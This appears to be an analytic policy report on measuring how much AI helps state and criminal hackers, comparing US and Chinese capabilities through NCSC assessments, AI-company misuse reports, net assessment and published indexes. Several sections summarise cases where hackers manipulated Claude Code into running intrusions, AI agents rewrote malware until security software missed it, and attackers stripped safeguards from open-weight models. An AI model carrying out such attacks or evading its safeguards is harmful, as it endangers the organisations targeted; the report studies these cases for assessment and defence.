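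The evidence for strong models comes from tests like CAISI's. In June, CNAS (2026) assessed systems from seven Chinese developers and concluded that they could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. It urged governments to judge the risk by what Chinese systems can do, not just by how far they trail American ones. That makes sense for a hospital with outdated software, because a mediocre model may be able to break into it no matter how good the best American model is. The lag still matters to software companies, because a better American model gives them time to fix flaws before a Chinese model can find them. CNAS assessed what the models could contribute, but a Chinese unit might still use them badly or not at all.

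To show a gain, an analyst has to compare hackers with and without AI. The cleanest comparison is an experiment in which one team gets a model, an equally skilled team does not, and both attack the same practice network. A government can run this experiment with its own hackers but not with China's, so it could instead compare a foreign group's record before and after the group adopted AI. Suppose the group used to take 20 days from break-in to theft and now takes 12. If similar groups without AI went from 20 days to 15 over the same period because of better ordinary tools, AI saved about three days rather than eight. This method requires knowing which groups use AI, and it gets harder as more of them do.

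The gain also depends on which part of the work AI speeds up. Suppose an operation takes 100 days, of which hackers spend 40 researching and writing tools and 60 waiting for a victim's mistake or a superior's approval. A model that does the research and writing ten times as fast cuts the operation to 64 days. A unit that runs one operation at a time could then run about 56 percent more of them in a year, a large gain but far less than tenfold. Analysts can't estimate this gain from a benchmark score alone, because the score doesn't measure the time spent waiting.

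Hackers can also use models from other countries. DIA's director wrote in 2026 that Russia lags significantly in AI, but a Russian unit can rent an American model under a false name or download a Chinese one. Ranking countries by the quality of their models is therefore a poor way to estimate whose hackers gain the most from AI.

### The British assessments of 2024 and 2025

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published much more detailed estimates of this gain than the American agencies have. The NCSC bases these estimates on classified intelligence and on academic, industry and open sources. On the British government's probability scale, which differs slightly from the American one, "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 percent, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent, and "almost certain" means 95 percent or more.

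#### January 2024: who gains, and at which task

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume of cyber attacks and heighten their impact, but unevenly. It estimated the gain, or "uplift", for three classes of hacker at each stage of an attack.

| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organized crime | Less-skilled hackers |
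|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and other attack tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through a network after a break-in | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

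The NCSC's scale rises from minimal to "moderate uplift", then "uplift", then "significant uplift", so "uplift" on its own means more than "moderate uplift". The NCSC attached no numbers to these grades.

The least skilled hackers gain the most in several rows of the table because they start from so little, but a skilled group with a smaller proportional gain can be more dangerous. Suppose a state unit breaks into 100 networks a year and AI adds 10 percent, while a gang of novices breaks into four and AI doubles that. The state unit adds ten break-ins and the gang adds four. NCSC thought highly capable states were "almost certainly" best placed to use AI in advanced operations, because they had the money, expertise and data. It saw a realistic possibility that some of them had collected enough malware to train a model to write new malware that evades security filters. But it considered the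 more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025.

NCSC's main stated assumption was that no breakthrough to transformative AI would occur in the period. It also said that if hackers harnessed AI effectively, cyber operations would become more numerous, more complex and more damaging. This is a weak test because a war, cheaper ordinary tools or a rise in ransom payments could cause the same increase. The number of successful attacks could also stay flat, even if AI had helped attackers a lot, because defenders had used it well too.

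#### May 2025: finding flaws in software

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, moved the emphasis from phishing to finding and exploiting software flaws. The table lists its main judgments.

| Judgment | Probability term |
|---|---|
| AI will keep making parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient | Almost certainly |
| The most significant development will be AI help in finding and exploiting software flaws | Highly likely |
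| More states and other groups will get AI-enabled intrusion tools | Highly likely |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced hackers, if defenders fall behind or change nothing | Realistic possibility |
| Developers will achieve fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defense | Remote chance |

NCSC again ranked types of actor without naming a country. It wrote that in the near term only highly capable states with enough money, expertise and good training data could use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. It thought most other groups were almost certain to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It also expected AI to shorten the time between a flaw's announcement and the first attacks on it, which had already fallen to days.

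NCSC's judgment on full automation is the easiest to check, although people could argue about what counts as "advanced". Kimi K3's one complete run through a simulated company network in July 2026 came close to what NCSC had judged unlikely, but the network had no defenders, so the result doesn't refute the judgment. One automated attack in 2026 wouldn't prove the estimate unreasonable either, because events rated "unlikely" still happen about a quarter to a third of the time. NCSC also warned in the same assessment that technical surprise was likely.

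### The American ranking of 2026

By contrast, the cyber section of the U.S. Intelligence Community's March 2026 assessment compared countries without discussing what any of them gains from AI. It called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks, and Russia a persistent and advanced one. It said both countries were still developing their best attack capabilities and positioning them for use against the United States.

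The agencies were less impressed by Iran, whose hackers had succeeded against weaker opponents such as Albania but struggled to respond to Israeli cyber attacks during the 12-day war in 2025. The agencies described North Korea's program as sophisticated and agile and estimated that its cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes bring in at least $1 billion a year.

This is mostly evidence about hackers' skill, persistence and past success, so even combined with China's top place among AI competitors, it doesn't show whose hackers gain the most from AI. China's may gain the most in absolute terms, because China runs so many operations. But NCSC's 2024 table suggests that weaker hackers improve more in proportion, so AI might help Iran's hackers catch up. Neither government has published a ranking of countries by how much AI helps their hackers.

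When the Director of National Intelligence presented the assessment, she told senators that innovation in AI would "likely accelerate" cyber threats, and that both attackers and defenders would use AI to improve their speed and effectiveness (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She did not say which country's hackers would gain the most. Her only example was the extortion operation of August 2025, which an AI company had already described in public.

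### AI companies as an intelligence source

A hacker who uses a hosted model has to send every instruction to the company that runs it, so the company can examine both the instructions and the model's answers. When the model works as an agent, the company can often also see the commands it issues and their results. Investigators at a victim usually find only traces, and can seldom tell whether a person or a model typed a command. AI companies therefore have unusually good evidence about how hackers use AI, which governments find very hard to observe from outside.

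In March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026, Anthropic published reports on misuse of its Claude models. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also report on misuse of AI. Anthropic shares some of its findings with the authorities, so the agencies may know more about these cases than the public.

The companies have a commercial interest in what they report. A report of a dangerous operation can advertise both how powerful a company's model is and how well the company guards it. Anthropic also competes with some of those it accuses. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the company announced a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign together with attempts by Chinese AI firms to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts may still be true, but outsiders can't inspect the logs to check them.

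#### The Chinese campaign of September 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Fortune (2025) reported that the hackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into trying to break into about 30 targets worldwide, including large technology companies. Anthropic said that the AI carried out attacks itself instead of just advising the hackers.

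Anthropic stated its attribution with "high confidence". Intelligence estimates use the same phrase, but a private company doesn't have to follow Directive 203 or explain how it reached that level of confidence. Some security researchers complained that the company had not published indicators of compromise, technical traces that defenders can look for on their own networks. Some also doubted that the AI had worked as independently as the company claimed.

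The company's evidence is strongest on what the users asked Claude to do, because it could read the requests. It is weaker on who they were, since a company has to infer that from things like account details, working habits and choice of targets. It is weakest on what the group gained from using Claude. A state-sponsored group could presumably have attacked 30 organizations without Claude, perhaps with more people or over a longer period. Estimating the gain would require knowing how many more people and how much more time the group would have needed.

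#### A Russian campaign against Ukraine and its suppliers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) comes closer to such an estimate. The company defined uplift as how much more harm hackers caused with AI than they would have without it, and considered their speed, scale and depth. Its main espionage case was a group that used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents modified it until the software no longer detected it.

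The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took email records from at least eight organizations and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. Because these thefts succeeded, the case is better evidence of effect than a list of attempted break-ins.

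Anthropic was more cautious in attributing this operation than it had been with the Chinese campaign. It wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator spoke Russian, and the group's methods and targets fit Russian espionage. The group's interest in Ukrainian officials and drone suppliers is quite persuasive evidence of a Russian link, since few other governments would be as interested in both.

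Outsiders can also check more of this case. Anthropic named the malware and included a section on indicators of compromise. It also cited a July 2026 Microsoft report on how the group stole data and delivered malware through hotel networks. Microsoft sees different evidence than an AI company does, so its report supports the account of the operation. However, Anthropic did not say that Microsoft had independently found that the hackers used AI.

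If the attribution is right, these hackers also carried out the 2020 operation against American government departments, so they were highly capable long before Claude existed. The company did not estimate how many of the eight organizations they would have reached without Claude. Its most striking claim about the gain from AI is that attackers can now, "at least in theory", replace detected malware faster than defenders can develop and deploy new ways to detect it.

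The case also shows why analysts shouldn't infer how much AI helps a country's hackers from that country's own AI industry. The hackers were probably Russian, but they used Claude, an American model. Export controls on chips would not have stopped them, though better checks on Claude's users might have.

#### Criminals with the same methods

Anthropic found that other hackers had copied the method it first saw in the 2025 Chinese campaign. By September 2026 the method had spread to every class of actor the company investigated, including lone criminals and a political activist using stolen access keys. Anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. In most of the operations, AI executed or coordinated the attacks, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

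This fits badly with the importance NCSC gave to states with plenty of money and data. NCSC could fairly reply that it was writing about AI's full potential in advanced operations, which a criminal who robs many poorly defended companies hasn't reached. In 2024 it also judged that there was a realistic possibility that expertise and resources would matter less as better models spread. The company's cases suggest this has started to happen, at least for attacks on ordinary businesses.

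The company gave times for some of the criminal cases. A group of suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, hackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. But the company gave no times for the same criminals, or similar ones, working without AI. Skilled people with ordinary scripts can also steal data quickly, so some of that speed may not come from AI.

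The spread of these methods also makes attribution harder. Investigators used to treat an unusually skilled attack as a hint that a state was responsible, but Anthropic wrote that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. If a lone criminal can now run a campaign that once took a team, agencies that still rely on that hint will blame states too often.

#### North Korea's remote workers

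One of the clearest public cases of a state gaining from AI involves fraud rather than hacking. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) covers North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies. The wages were meant to help fund the country's weapons programs. About 61 percent of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, and another 26 percent was other programming.

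The company wrote that they seemed unable to do basic technical work or communicate professionally without AI. If so, most of them would probably have lost their jobs or never got them without it. But North Korea ran such schemes before language models were useful, with people it had trained at length. AI therefore seems to have given it a cheaper way to staff an existing scheme, and perhaps a way to expand it.

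North Korea's scheme to get insiders hired at companies matters for cyber operations because an employee already has access to the network. The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote in 2026 that North Korea's growing use of insiders threatens even companies with stronger defenses. It did not mention that AI helps the insiders get hired.

### How one extortion case changed in the retelling

The same August 2025 report contains the case that Gabbard appears to have used in her testimony. Anthropic wrote that "a cybercriminal" had used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it, potentially affecting at least 17 organizations in a month. The victims were in government, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. The AI helped find vulnerable systems, break into networks and sort the stolen data. It also analyzed victims' finances to work out how much ransom to demand.

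The company blamed one criminal and named no state. Its reconstruction of the person's instructions to Claude includes a request to communicate in Russian. People speak Russian in many countries, so the request is weak evidence of where the person lives, but it gives little reason to suspect China. The report separately describes a Chinese hacker who used Claude in almost every stage of an attack.

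The Japan Times (2025) stayed close to this account, attributing the operation to "a hacker" and the information to the company, but it dropped the company's qualifier "potentially" when it wrote that the scheme had affected at least 17 organizations. In March 2026 Gabbard said that "cyber actors", in the plural, had used "an AI tool". She did not name the tool, the company, a country or her source. Her prepared text, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), doesn't name them either. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) shows that she repeated the example to a House committee the next day, again without naming them.

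She almost certainly meant the same case, because she described the same crime in the same month and listed the same kinds of victims in the same order. The date also suggests that she was relying on the company's report. The report came out in late August and covered the preceding month, so some of the attacks probably took place in July.

Defense One then reported that Gabbard had described a "China-run" operation. Neither her opening statement nor the company's report supports this. The reporter may have confused it with the Chinese case in the same company report, or with the espionage campaign that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Gabbard had also listed China first among cyber threats shortly before giving the example.

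Within seven months, accounts of the case attributed it first to a lone criminal, then to several cyber actors, and then to a Chinese operation. An analyst who read the later versions first might count the case as evidence that Chinese state hackers gain from AI, and might think that both the US government and the press had confirmed it. The agencies may have had their own evidence, since the company shared technical details with partners, but Gabbard cited none. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources. A phrase such as "according to the company that makes the tool" would have let senators judge the example for themselves.

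Anthropic's original account also needs to be read with caution. The company put the ransom demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in one place and wrote elsewhere that they sometimes exceeded $500,000. Several of the illustrations, including a ransom note, are simulations rather than recovered documents. Anthropic also wrote that AI lets a single operator have the impact of a whole criminal team. This is plausible if impact means the amount of data stolen, but the company did not report how many victims paid.

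### Operations that AI companies cannot see

A case appears in Anthropic's reports only if the hackers used Claude, the company caught them, and it chose to publish what it found. Anthropic wrote that it publishes the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Readers can't use these cases to estimate how common AI-assisted hacking is or which country does the most of it.

AI companies cannot detect operations in which hackers run an open-weight model on their own computers or use a private model that their government built. Suppose a state runs 100 AI-assisted operations in a year, 20 of them using an American company's service, and the company detects half of those 20. It can report at most ten. The next year the state runs 200 operations but uses the American service for only ten, and the company again detects half. It can now report at most five, so an analyst who relied on its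 reports would think that activity had halved when it had doubled.

The hackers who disappear from view are probably the more careful ones. A careful military unit has good reason to avoid a foreign company's servers, where people who cooperate with the American government could see its targets and methods. Criminals, and intelligence services that want the best available model quickly, may accept the risk. Company reports may therefore describe too many careless hackers and too few of the units that matter most in a war. Blocking more misuse could also push hackers toward models that nobody monitors, although it would still deny them the American ones.

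PLA purchasing records suggest that this concern is realistic for China. IANS reported that in an October 2024 notice the military requested Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, where it could adapt them to its own needs. In January 2026 the military sought servers for a command information system that would support development with Qwen and DeepSeek. These notices aren't about hacking, but an organization that runs models on its own network for office work could also run them there for cyber operations.

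The gap affects estimates of how much AI can add to hackers' abilities, as well as how often they use it. Nearly all the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, the company found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. The published cases are evidence of what hackers can do with weaker American models. Anyone who downloads a strong open-weight model and removes its safeguards may be able to do more.

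The House Homeland Security Committee wrote that hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. It cited public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran the model locally, no AI company would have received the requests, and investigators would have had to find out about the AI from traces the attack left behind. The tool's Chinese origin is weak evidence of who the attacker was, because people anywhere can download both the tool and the model.

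### Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force

The best public evidence of a link between a Chinese AI developer and Chinese military hackers is the series of visits to Zhipu's headquarters, which the House committees described in an annex to their November 2026 report. IANS identified the visitors' unit as the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare.

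The bureau belongs to a state with some of the world's most active hackers, and Zhipu's newest model is unusually good at building attacks. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that Zhipu is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the company. These facts alone don't show that Zhipu has already made the bureau's hackers more dangerous.

The visits don't show that, because their purpose is unknown. The visitors might have come to buy a model, recruit engineers or warn the company about foreign spies. They might also have come to discuss signals intelligence work unrelated to hacking, such as translating intercepted messages. According to IANS, the committees also identified no live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek, the model it had requested for its cyber training.

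The bureau could download Zhipu's published models like anyone else, without any contact with the company. The visits would matter more if they gave the bureau something the public can't get, such as an unreleased model, a version trained on the bureau's own hacking data, or engineers to help run it. Any of these would make tests of the published model a poor guide to what the bureau has.

A contract or an intercepted message could show what Zhipu supplied. Traces of a Zhipu model in a break-in by the bureau would be evidence that the bureau used it. But other hackers can use the same published model, so investigators would have to identify the bureau by other means. To estimate the gain, the agencies would also need to know how many networks the bureau broke into before it had the model, how long that took and how many people it needed. The NSA may well have been collecting this information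 for years, but none of it is public.

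## Net assessment: comparing both sides

American officials can't judge how worried to be about Chinese hackers by studying only the hackers, because the damage also depends on the defenses they meet. Suppose Chinese hackers cut the time they need to exploit a newly announced software flaw from ten days to five, while American companies cut the time they need to fix it from twenty days to four. The hackers used to have ten days to attack unprotected companies, and now they have none, but an analyst who looked only at China would report that they had become twice as fast. Net assessment is meant to catch this by comparing both sides over time.

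### The method, step by step

Andrew Marshall developed net assessment at the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which he directed from 1973 to 2015. In *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), Yang Zi of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls the method diagnostic because analysts use it to find out what is characteristic of a competitor. Marshall's analysts counted weapons and also studied history, economics and culture. The work has roughly five steps.

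1. Choose the contest. "Who is ahead in AI?" is too broad. A usable question names two sides, something both of them want to do, and a period of years.
2. Compare forces and habits. Analysts count people, equipment and money, but they also study how each organization trains, buys, promotes and makes decisions.
3. Look for asymmetries, meaning things that are cheap or easy for one side and expensive or hard for the other. A country with long borders, for example, may have to spend far more on air defense than its rival spends on bombers.
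4. Project the trends, and ask what could break them. RSIS puts the office's horizon at 10 to 50 years.
5. Ask how each side sees the other. A rival acts on its own estimate of the balance, even if that estimate is wrong.

All five steps depend on judgment, so two competent teams could follow them and reach different conclusions. But the method requires analysts to examine their own side, which a threat assessment usually leaves out.

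### Who could absorb AI into cyber operations faster?

The steps are easier to follow on a real question, such as whether American or Chinese military hackers will adopt new AI models faster over the next five years. Speed here means the time between a company releasing a model and hacking units using it routinely.

On the American side, the best models come from domestic companies, and the military wants to use them. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials had previewed a strategy emphasizing offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. The military was also reorganizing its cyber forces, which could eventually speed up adoption but may slow it while people change jobs.

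The Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The vacancies will delay new systems if those systems need the office's help to get approved. If commanders can go ahead without it, the vacancies may make adoption faster and mistakes more likely. An assessor would have to find out which is true before counting the vacancies as an advantage for either side.

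The PLA has asked suppliers for software to run DeepSeek, Qwen and other models on an internal network, and for a cyber range that works with DeepSeek. Most of the AI requests that CSET studied had short deadlines, which suggests that Chinese units can get prototypes quickly, though a prototype is still far from routine use.

The two sides differ most in how they get their models. A PLA unit can download a leading Chinese model and run it without anyone's permission. An American unit usually gets a better model, but it needs a contract with the developer and a secure place to run it. American units could also download Chinese models, but Congress has banned DeepSeek from intelligence systems.

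A little arithmetic shows how speed of adoption and the lag between models interact. Call the lag L. American units take A months to put a new American model into routine use, and Chinese units take C months to do the same with a Chinese model that matches it. Chinese hackers will be first to work at that level if

L + C < A.

If Chinese models trail American ones by six months, and Chinese units take three months to adopt a new model while American units take twelve, Chinese units would be using a comparable model nine months after the American release and American units after twelve. China would be ahead in use despite trailing by half a year in models. If American units needed only six months, they would be three months ahead. The American delay could even be negative, because a company may give an agency access to a model before releasing it.

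Projecting the trend requires estimating how all three numbers will change. Published estimates of L in 2026 range from about three to eight months, and it could reach nine according to one forecast. With the invented delays above, a nine-month lag would produce a tie. The American delay may matter more over five years, because the White House has ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and that order could succeed or fail regardless of what China does.

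The last step is to consider how each side perceives the other. A Chinese planner who reads about an American strategy for offensive cyber operations with AI may assume that American units already work this way, and hurry to catch up. An American planner who reads PLA tenders may make the same mistake about Chinese units. Both militaries announce plans more readily than they admit failures, so each probably overestimates the other's progress.

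Public evidence suggests roughly even odds that China adopts faster, but confidence is low because neither A nor C is public. The US government could measure A by asking its own units, which would probably improve the assessment more than another year of collecting Chinese tenders.

### The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

Marshall's office was the obvious place to ask such a question. It grew out of a 1973 agreement between Henry Kissinger and the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, according to CNAS. It had only about a dozen employees and about $20 million a year for research, much of which went to outside contractors. Its reports went directly to the Pentagon's senior leaders so that other officials couldn't block or weaken them. In the 1990s, the office concluded that China's leaders wanted the means to overturn the American-led order, at a time when many in Washington expected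 China to become a cooperative partner.

Outsiders know very little about the office's work on AI. RSIS notes that the office's specific projects are classified, and credits it with promoting the "Revolution in Military Affairs", the idea that new technology and new ways of organizing forces can together transform warfare. That idea is relevant to AI, but readers can't tell from it what the office thought of Chinese AI.

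#### The closure in March 2025

On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo "disestablishing" the Office of Net Assessment. Breaking Defense (2025), which obtained the memo, reported that he ordered civilian employees moved to other posts, sent military staff back to their services and canceled the office's contracts. He also asked for a plan to rebuild the office, due within 30 days.

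Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, had urged Hegseth in January to close the office. He called it "wasteful and ineffective" and claimed that closing it would save more than $20 million a year, according to The Independent. *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, noted other critics' complaints that the office had neglected the wars the United States was fighting. It also described the office as often secretive and sometimes opaque.

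The $20 million saving is only about one dollar in every 42,500 of the Pentagon's budget of about $850 billion. A small saving doesn't show that the money was well spent, though, and Grassley's stronger complaint was that the office had failed to improve the country's defense. CNAS can point to the early warning about China, but judging the office fairly would also require a list of its forecasts that turned out wrong. That list is hard to compile because of secrecy and because forecasts that reach decades ahead take too long to check.

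The complaint about current wars is weaker, because many other parts of the Pentagon worked on those wars and this office existed to look further ahead. A version of it is reasonable for AI, since estimates of the lag between models go out of date within weeks, so a 20-year projection of test scores would be worthless. But military habits change much more slowly, and an office with a long horizon could usefully study how the PLA trains its officers or how much it trusts software, and leave the ranking of models to CAISI.

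RSIS predicted that the closure would leave the Pentagon with less foresight, a poorer understanding of Chinese strategy, a smaller advantage over China, and analysts more exposed to political pressure. It suspected a political motive, since a Pentagon account had accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". It also called the closure "a major win for China", which exaggerates the effect of closing an office of a dozen people, all of whom kept jobs in the department. The concern about political pressure is more convincing, because an analyst who moves to an ordinary post can still write the same report, but it has to pass through superiors who may have programs to defend.

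On October 24, 2025, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the closed Office of Net Assessment but downgraded it. The encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment*, which cites that report, says the restored office has a smaller budget. As of December 2026, the office appears to exist in reduced form. How far it was downgraded depends partly on whether its reports still go straight to the secretary.

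The White House called for AI net assessments in its July 2025 Action Plan, after the Pentagon had closed its Office of Net Assessment and before it restored the office. Other offices could have done the work, but without the team that had specialized in the method for 50 years.

### What Congress proposed

Some members of Congress wanted the intelligence agencies to write net assessments too. The intelligence bill that reached the full U.S. House in November 2025 would have required the Director of National Intelligence to compare China's economic, technological, financial, trade, industrial and diplomatic power with that of the United States. The director would have had to send the first assessment to the intelligence committees within 180 days and update it regularly.

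AI would have fallen under technology. Military power was not on the list, although the director would also have had to describe what China's activities in the listed areas meant for national security. Such an assessment might have compared the two sides' chip production and AI companies but not how quickly their hackers adopt models.

The bill also let analysts use every kind of source on China but only open sources on the United States. The restriction is reasonable, since Americans generally don't want intelligence agencies studying their own country with secret methods, but it would have weakened the comparison. In the cyber example, the American delay in adopting models is probably classified, so the analysts would have had to guess a number that another part of the government knew.

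The intelligence provisions that the U.S. Congress passed in December 2025 have no section heading that mentions net assessment, although they include the section on a mission manager for China that came right after this requirement in the House bill.

#### The 2026 amendment on artificial general intelligence

In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, filed an amendment on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027, introduced in the House in May as *H. R. 8800* (2026). *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of fields, including hacking, persuasion, research and self-improvement. Filing an amendment doesn't change the law. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments get a vote, and the Senate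 has to agree to the final bill.

The amendment would set up an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. A special cell would follow the progress of China and other adversaries and write classified assessments, at least once a year, of autonomous weapons, command, intelligence analysis, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It would also keep a secret database of Chinese military AI programs, listing their key people, suppliers and expected timelines.

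Most of this is threat assessment, since it concerns only the adversary. Other duties cover the American side. The Pentagon would have to run wargames on how advanced AI could disrupt its existing war plans or create opportunities, and look for gaps in its own legal powers and staff. It would also have to judge how well export controls hold China back. If the same people combined all this, the result would be fairly close to a net assessment.

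The Pentagon would also have to define tiers of AGI by what the systems can do, and use those tiers to decide what intelligence to collect. This less conspicuous duty might help analysts more, because events could show whether a forecast of when China will reach a given tier was wrong. The public threat assessments have no such thresholds for AI, which is one reason they are hard to refute.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. The official in charge of the cell would also run a secret program to develop countermeasures against enemy AI, so he would have an interest in the threat being judged large. Marshall's office, by contrast, ran no weapons programs. Staffing could also be difficult. At least half the technical staff would need graduate-level education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and they would rotate through leading AI companies for at least 90 days at a time.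 The Pentagon has already had trouble filling ten posts in its office for responsible AI.

### Published indexes and their weights

Several institutions outside government compare national power in cyber operations or technology, including the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, Harvard's Belfer Center, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank. SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the United States and China.

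| Study | What it compares | Weights | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| IISS, 2021 and 2023 | Cyber power of 15 states, then ten more, in seven categories such as doctrine, intelligence and offense | No numerical weights | United States alone in the top tier of three, China in the second |
| Belfer cyber index, 2020 and 2022 | Cyber power of 30 states | Capability multiplied by intent for each national goal | United States first, China second |
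| Belfer technology index, 2025 | 25 countries in five technologies | Chips 35%, AI 25%, biotechnology 20%, space 15%, quantum 5% | United States first, China second |
| SCSP, 2025 | AI in the two countries | None stated | "Contested" |

IISS called its 2021 study a net assessment, but it mostly describes each country in turn and has less on what would happen if two of them fought. It is therefore a good source mainly for the second step of the method. Its categories also cover cyber power in general, so a high tier doesn't show that a country's hackers gain much from AI.

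Belfer's cyber index multiplies capability by intent, which has a large effect on the rankings. A country that scores 0.8 for capability and 0.3 for intent gets 0.24. A country with 0.5 for both gets 0.25 and ranks higher, although the first could do more damage if its intent changed. The index also relies on public evidence, so secrecy distorts the results. In 2020 the Netherlands came fifth and Israel missed the top ten. A year later, IISS put Israel in its second tier, alongside China and Russia.

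SCSP judged both the current position and the direction of the AI race to be "contested", with moderate confidence in each. For the United States, it cited private AI investment almost nine times China's in 2023, 897 new AI companies that year, and a handful of firms that had built most of the world's foundation models. For China, it cited the largest number of language-model developers, strong universities, and reports that DeepSeek's V3 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also noted that American AI patents and publications were starting to decline in number.

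These are mostly measures of inputs and model performance. The one clear example of adoption is AI in industrial robots, and none of them covers armed forces. SCSP did not explain how it weighed nine times the investment against a larger number of developers, so another analyst with the same facts could as easily have written "United States ahead". The verdict "contested" would also fit almost any result unless one country were far ahead.

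#### How weights reverse a ranking

Norland and Sudland, the invented countries from the discussion of AI's four layers, show how much the choice of weights can matter. The scores below, out of 100, are also invented.

| | Inputs | Performance | Adoption | Effect | Norland's total | Sudland's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland's score | 90 | 60 | 70 | 20 | | |
| Sudland's score | 50 | 80 | 30 | 70 | | |
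| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 60 | 57.5 |
| Weights for long-term potential | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 73 | 54 |
| Weights for cyber operations now | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% | 44 | 67 |

Norland leads easily if the index measures potential, and Sudland does if it measures current hacking ability. With equal weights, the scores are so close that moving three percentage points of weight from inputs to effect puts Sudland ahead, 58.1 to 57.9. Nobody could show that 25 percent is clearly a better weight for inputs than 22, so the index should report a tie or show the range of weights over which each country leads.

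A country that leads in every category of an index ranks first under any weighting. The United States led in all five technologies in Belfer's technology index, so different weights would change only the size of its lead. Readers who want to know whether an index is robust can check for such a leader before they debate the weights.

### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks most comparisons of the United States and China give too much weight to invention. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that more attention should go to diffusion capacity, his term for a country's ability to spread a technology through its economy.

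His argument starts with the usual measures of technological power, such as research spending, papers, patents and start-ups, which all concern who creates something new. He pointed out to the senators that a 2022 report by their committee mentioned "innovation" or "crown jewels" more than ten times but never mentioned diffusion or adoption.

Ding next argued that growth depends on the use of new technology. He cited an estimate that 93 percent of productivity increases in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. Another study found that measures of how widely information about new products and processes had spread tracked later productivity more closely than research spending and patents did. A country can therefore grow rich by using other people's inventions, and Ding said that sustained growth has historically decided which great powers rise.

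This matters because the best inventors are not always the best adopters. Ding conceded that the two often go together, but argued that they can differ because of factors such as education, openness to trade, and institutions that help companies share technology. His example was the Soviet Union, which observers overestimated because they looked at its scientific achievements and it was bad at getting new technology into ordinary production.

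To support his claim about China, Ding split the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a widely used ranking of countries, into two groups, innovation and diffusion. He counted the quality of top universities as innovation, for instance, and links between companies and universities as diffusion. He then averaged each country's world ranks within each group.

| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion |
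|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

China trails the United States by about two places on innovation and about twenty on diffusion. An assessment that counted only innovation would rate the two countries nearly equal, so the weight given to diffusion changes the result. Ding also noted that American companies had a cloud adoption rate of over 85 percent in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate, and that 159 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China.

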